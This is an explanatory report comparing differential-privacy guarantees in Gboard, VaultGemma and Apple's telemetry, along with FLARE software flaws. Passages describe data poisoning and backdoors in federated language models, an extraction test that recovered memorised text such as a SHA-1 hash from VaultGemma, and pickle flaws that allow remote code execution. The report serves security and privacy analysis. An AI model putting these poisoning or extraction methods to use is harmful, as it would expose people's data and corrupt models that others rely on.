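Google has published detailed privacy documents for Gboard, its phone keyboard, and for VaultGemma, a language model. VaultGemma has a smaller ε than most Gboard models, but its ε covers a short stretch of text, while Gboard's covers everything a phone contributes. Outsiders could not check what ran on Gboard's training servers until Google moved some of the training into trusted execution environments (TEEs). That training now depends on types of hardware whose protections researchers have broken.

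### Gboard's guarantee for each phone

Gboard's language models suggest the next word and correct typing errors. In 2020, Google trained a Spanish model with clipping and noise and tested it for memorised text, but gave no formal privacy guarantee (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*). Its 2022 successor had a guarantee of ε = 8.9 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By February 2024, more than 30 models had guarantees with the same δ and an ε between 0.994 and 13.69 (Xu and Zhang, 2024, *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*).

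The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes that the server picks participants at random. Google can't do this because phones take part only while they are charging and on an unmetered connection, so it uses DP-FTRL, which coordinates the noise across rounds and does not need random selection. The privacy loss depends on how often one phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between, so a timer on each phone enforces a minimum wait before it can take part again.

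Small populations get weaker guarantees under this method. Google used the same noise scale and at least 6,500 phones per round for Portugal and the United States. Portugal had only about 830,000 suitable phones, so one phone could take part up to eight times in 530 rounds, and ε was 13.69. One US model had a population of at least 13 million phones, each phone took part at most twice in 1,360 rounds, and ε was 4.49. To get ε below 1 in Brazil, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round and limited each phone to two of the 2,000 rounds.

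The privacy guarantee applies per device and covers everything typed on it that enters training. It is therefore weaker for someone who uses two phones, and family members who share a phone are protected jointly. The adjacency rule replaces an absent phone's update with zeros, so the number of participants stays the same. This avoids the problem with private dataset sizes in Opacus.

The stated ε does not cover the public web pages on which Google first trains the models. It also excludes the privacy loss from tuning the settings and from choosing the final model after tests on users. The guarantee holds only for phones that obey the participation limits, but a phone that ignores them does not weaken the protection of other phones.

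Users have to trust Google to add the noise. Xu and colleagues published their core algorithm and accounting code, but outsiders could not confirm that the servers ran it. Only two of the models in the 2023 paper also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower. For those two, the server still added the noise after receiving the sum, and the researchers assumed an honest-but-curious server.

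### Attested servers for federated data

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), an earlier Google paper, points out that basic federated systems need either excessive noise on each device or an honest server. Google's newer system uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to avoid this choice. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for usage statistics, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends it to training. Google Research published an announcement with the same title as the training paper on 2 October 2026.

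1. Publish: Google records its key-management software in a public log, together with a policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data.
2. Check: the phone confirms that both are in the log.
3. Upload: the phone encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. Unlock: the key-management service, which itself runs in TEEs, gives decryption keys only to the listed programs.
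5. Train: a listed program trains the model inside TEEs and releases noisy results.

The phone uploads its training data instead of a model update. Under the usual definition of federated learning, this is central training on protected servers. In 2024 Google adopted a broader definition, based on whether clients control which programs may use their data and how those programs anonymise it.

Collecting the data first allows Google to plan when it uses each phone's contribution. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, the most times any phone took part fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between a phone's contributions rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. The new system also includes more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them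 all.

Daly and colleagues report a privacy budget three times smaller than that of the previous English model, with no significant change in how fast people typed or how often they corrected suggestions. Their budget is not an ε. It is ρ, from a related definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). With normally distributed noise, ρ is half the square of the largest shift that one phone can cause, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A standard conversion is

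ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, cutting ρ by about two-thirds, from 0.641 to 0.215, improves this ε by a little under half, from about 8.3 to 4.7.

The system also prevents a leak that could occur when training restarts after a crash. If Google could restart from any earlier round, the program might release the same result twice with different noise, and averaging the two would remove some of that noise. Suppose the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can resume from a state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

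### What the public log can and cannot establish

Outsiders can read the training program, rebuild the software and compare its fingerprint with the one in the policy, but they still have to work out whether the program is private. Daly and colleagues include a short sample program that adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a sum. If the sum without Ann's data is 30, the noisy result cannot exceed 40, so a result of 41 reveals that her data was included. The sample demonstrates the interface and does not train Gboard, but the system would run it if a policy listed it.

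Google can load settings and a private method of processing each user's data while the program runs. Auditors can see how the program uses these inputs, but not the inputs themselves. Google can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so random selection doesn't strengthen the calculated privacy guarantee.

Phone owners no longer have to rely on Google's claims about which program runs, but they have to trust the TEEs, which use AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. The physical attacks described earlier broke both, and Google controls access to its data centres. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have limitations. A successful attack could expose more than in the old design, because the servers now process the training text instead of updates calculated from it.

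Because the server now calculates the updates inside the TEE, a malicious phone can no longer poison the model by multiplying its update by 100, but it can still upload false text. If someone later discovers a backdoor, investigators can't simply decrypt the uploads to find the cause. The policy fixes the permitted programs before each phone uploads, so a tracing program would have to be on the list already. It would also have to run before the decryption keys expire, which takes 30 days in one of the paper's examples.

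### VaultGemma and repeated text

VaultGemma has one billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest model Google has trained on the attested system. Google trained it from the start with DP-SGD on the same text as Gemma 2, an earlier model. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

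The guarantee protects individual sequences rather than people or whole documents. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. If a short document appears in seven sequences, its guarantee under group privacy weakens to ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google post also called *VaultGemma*, acknowledge that the model can learn a fact that appears in many sequences. They say user-level privacy would be better where developers know which user supplied which data.

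Google sampled about a million passages from VaultGemma's training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact or close matches, while every other Gemma model in the comparison produced some. VaultGemma was much less accurate than Gemma 3, a recent model of similar size. It answered 11% of one set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 and 6% for GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

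*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, an outside test by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, found memorised text in VaultGemma. The test used 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 with two billion parameters and 10.7% for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8%.

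Diwan and colleagues did not have the training data, so they could not rule out that some of these completions were good guesses. But in one case the model completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a long, random-looking code that it would almost certainly not have guessed. The result is consistent with the guarantee for one sequence, and it shows why Google's test found nothing, since most passages in a random sample are unlikely to have many copies.

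Diwan and colleagues also asked the model for contact details 200 times and twice got information that matched real people. They caution that this is not evidence of memorisation, because the prompts used common names and they could not check whether the details were in the training data.

Outsiders can download VaultGemma and repeat such tests, but they can't confirm from the model that Google added the right amount of noise. The technical report describes a form of Poisson sampling with fixed-size batches, so its stated ε does not rely on the shuffling shortcut described earlier. The training also used components from JAX-Privacy, in which Cebere and colleagues found no errors.

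### Apple's daily privacy budget

What an ε covers was already in dispute in 2017. Apple used local differential privacy to collect statistics such as which emojis people typed. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found that Apple renewed the privacy budget every day, so the total ε for four applications could reach 16 times the number of days since a user had opted in, or 480 after 30 days.

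Tang and colleagues could study Apple's settings because the noise was added on devices they controlled. They found that a test version of iOS 11 doubled the privacy parameter for emojis and allowed ten records in a report instead of one. They praised Apple for using local differential privacy, but asked it to publish its code and let users control the privacy loss.

Wired reported that Apple strongly disputed the ε values and said its system added different amounts of noise to different kinds of data. In the same article, Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, described a system that uploads a medical condition every day with ε = 14. He said analysts could be 50% certain that a person had the condition after one upload, and almost completely certain after two. These figures fit a condition that affects one person in a million, because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million.

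Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 4 for emojis, with one submission a day. Apple keeps the data for up to three months and stores no identifiers or IP addresses. Access Now replied that this does not refute the finding that the total privacy loss has no long-run limit. The simplest accounting, which adds the daily values, would give an ε of 360 over 90 days for emojis alone. Removing identifiers makes it harder to combine one person's submissions, but users have to trust Apple to remove them.

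### Why equal values of ε can differ

The table compares what these systems protect and what outsiders can verify.

| System | Protected unit, ε and δ | Who must be trusted | What outsiders can check | Memorisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, by 2024 | One device over a training run; ε from 0.994 to 13.69, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Google, to add the noise correctly | Published algorithm and accounting, but not the running server | Google tested an earlier model in 2020 |
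| Gboard on attested servers, 2026 | One device over a training run; ρ = 0.215 in the best test | AMD or Intel, and those with physical access to the servers | Logged programs and policies, but not all runtime inputs | None in Daly and colleagues |
| VaultGemma, 2025 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens; ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Google, to prepare the data and add the noise correctly | The finished model and a description of its training | Google found none; Diwan and colleagues found repeated text |
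| Apple's emoji statistics | One daily submission; ε = 4 | Apple's device software, and Apple's promise not to link submissions | Settings and reports on the device | Not applicable |

If all four systems had an ε of 2 and a negligible δ, that ε would cover a whole training run for a Gboard user. For someone whose address appears in 20 VaultGemma sequences, the group privacy bound for the address would be an ε of 40. The total ε could reach 60 for an Apple user who submits data on 30 days.

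The Apple user would still have one advantage, because local noise protects each submission from Apple itself. Hu and colleagues found that training settings can change how much a model reveals even when ε and the protected unit are the same.

### Security flaws in federated software

An attacker may not need specialised attacks if the software connecting the participants has an ordinary security flaw. The published flaws in FLARE, Nvidia's federated learning toolkit, have two main causes.

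The first is unsafe loading of data. Programs convert objects such as model updates into bytes before sending them, and the receiver converts them back. Data in Python's pickle format can carry instructions that run when the receiver converts it back, so loading an untrusted message may run an attacker's code.

- INCIBE's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) describes this flaw in the FLARE module that manages the credentials participants use to identify one another. An attacker on the network needed no account, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.
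- OSV's *PYSEC-2022-257* (2022) records a second pickle flaw, which Nvidia fixed a few versions later.
- MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) records a similar flaw in another FLARE message format. This attacker needs a low-level account, which a malicious participant might already have.

The second cause is weak authorisation. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) describes a flaw in FLARE's web dashboard that let a remote attacker gain higher privileges by changing an identifier that the software should have checked.

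All four are software faults that also occur in programs with no privacy features. Federated learning makes them more dangerous because it requires organisations that may not trust one another to exchange complex messages. If an attacker can run code on a hospital's machine, secure aggregation does not protect the records stored there. An attacker who can run code on the server gains the powers of a malicious server and may be able to switch off central noise.

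Most of the library errors that Cebere and colleagues found came from the code that implements differential privacy. Such errors can make a stated ε false without causing any visible fault, but they don't let an attacker take over a machine.

### NIST's guidance and the effect of combining methods

NIST says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. It gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database, an absolute promise that differential privacy cannot support.

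Near and colleagues published the final guidelines in March 2025, replacing a 2023 draft, to help organisations judge such claims. The guidelines describe the privacy hazards mentioned earlier and arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid". They are guidelines for evaluation, so citing them does not show that a vendor has passed a test. Developers can also compare their choices with those in a public registry of deployments that Cebere and colleagues mention.

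NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers attacks on the wider system. Its warning about models trained under encryption means that encryption does not replace differential privacy and that neither method removes the risk of model poisoning.

Combining secure aggregation with differential privacy can also introduce new errors. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so phones must round their updates. An update of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but rounding it to (1, 1) increases its length to about 1.41. Noise calculated for a clipping limit of 1 is then too small. Xu and colleagues reduced this effect by multiplying updates by a large constant before rounding, and based their privacy accounting on the slightly larger limit that rounding still required.

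They also disclosed that the program that trained the models omitted a step in their published algorithm. The step stops large values from wrapping around in the sum. Wrapping could have greatly increased one phone's effect, but they calculated that the chance of it was below 2 × 10⁻²⁷, so the omission was harmless in practice. Outsiders could not have discovered the omission from the published algorithm.

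### Evidence of attacks on live systems

None of the tests and advisories above documents a criminal stealing training data from a live federated system or planting a backdoor in one. Diwan and colleagues came closest to a real leak by extracting text from a publicly downloadable model, but that text was already public. Google's researchers added the 189 devices to Gboard's training as part of a study.

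Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded the exploitation status of the 2026 message flaw in FLARE as "none". In CISA's system, this means that there was no evidence of active exploitation and no public demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, though someone could still have used it in secret.

A lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none have occurred when victims would be unlikely to notice them. Code that takes over a server may leave unfamiliar processes or network traffic. An honest-but-curious server that copies updates and analyses them later leaves no sign visible to clients. Membership inference can look like ordinary use of a model, and backdoors are hard to notice for the reasons given earlier.

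If victims notice and report only one attack in 20, ten attacks would have a 60% chance of producing no reports. If they notice and report half, the chance would be about 0.1%. A lack of reports would therefore be fairly good evidence against frequent, disruptive attacks, but very weak evidence against attacks that are hard to notice.
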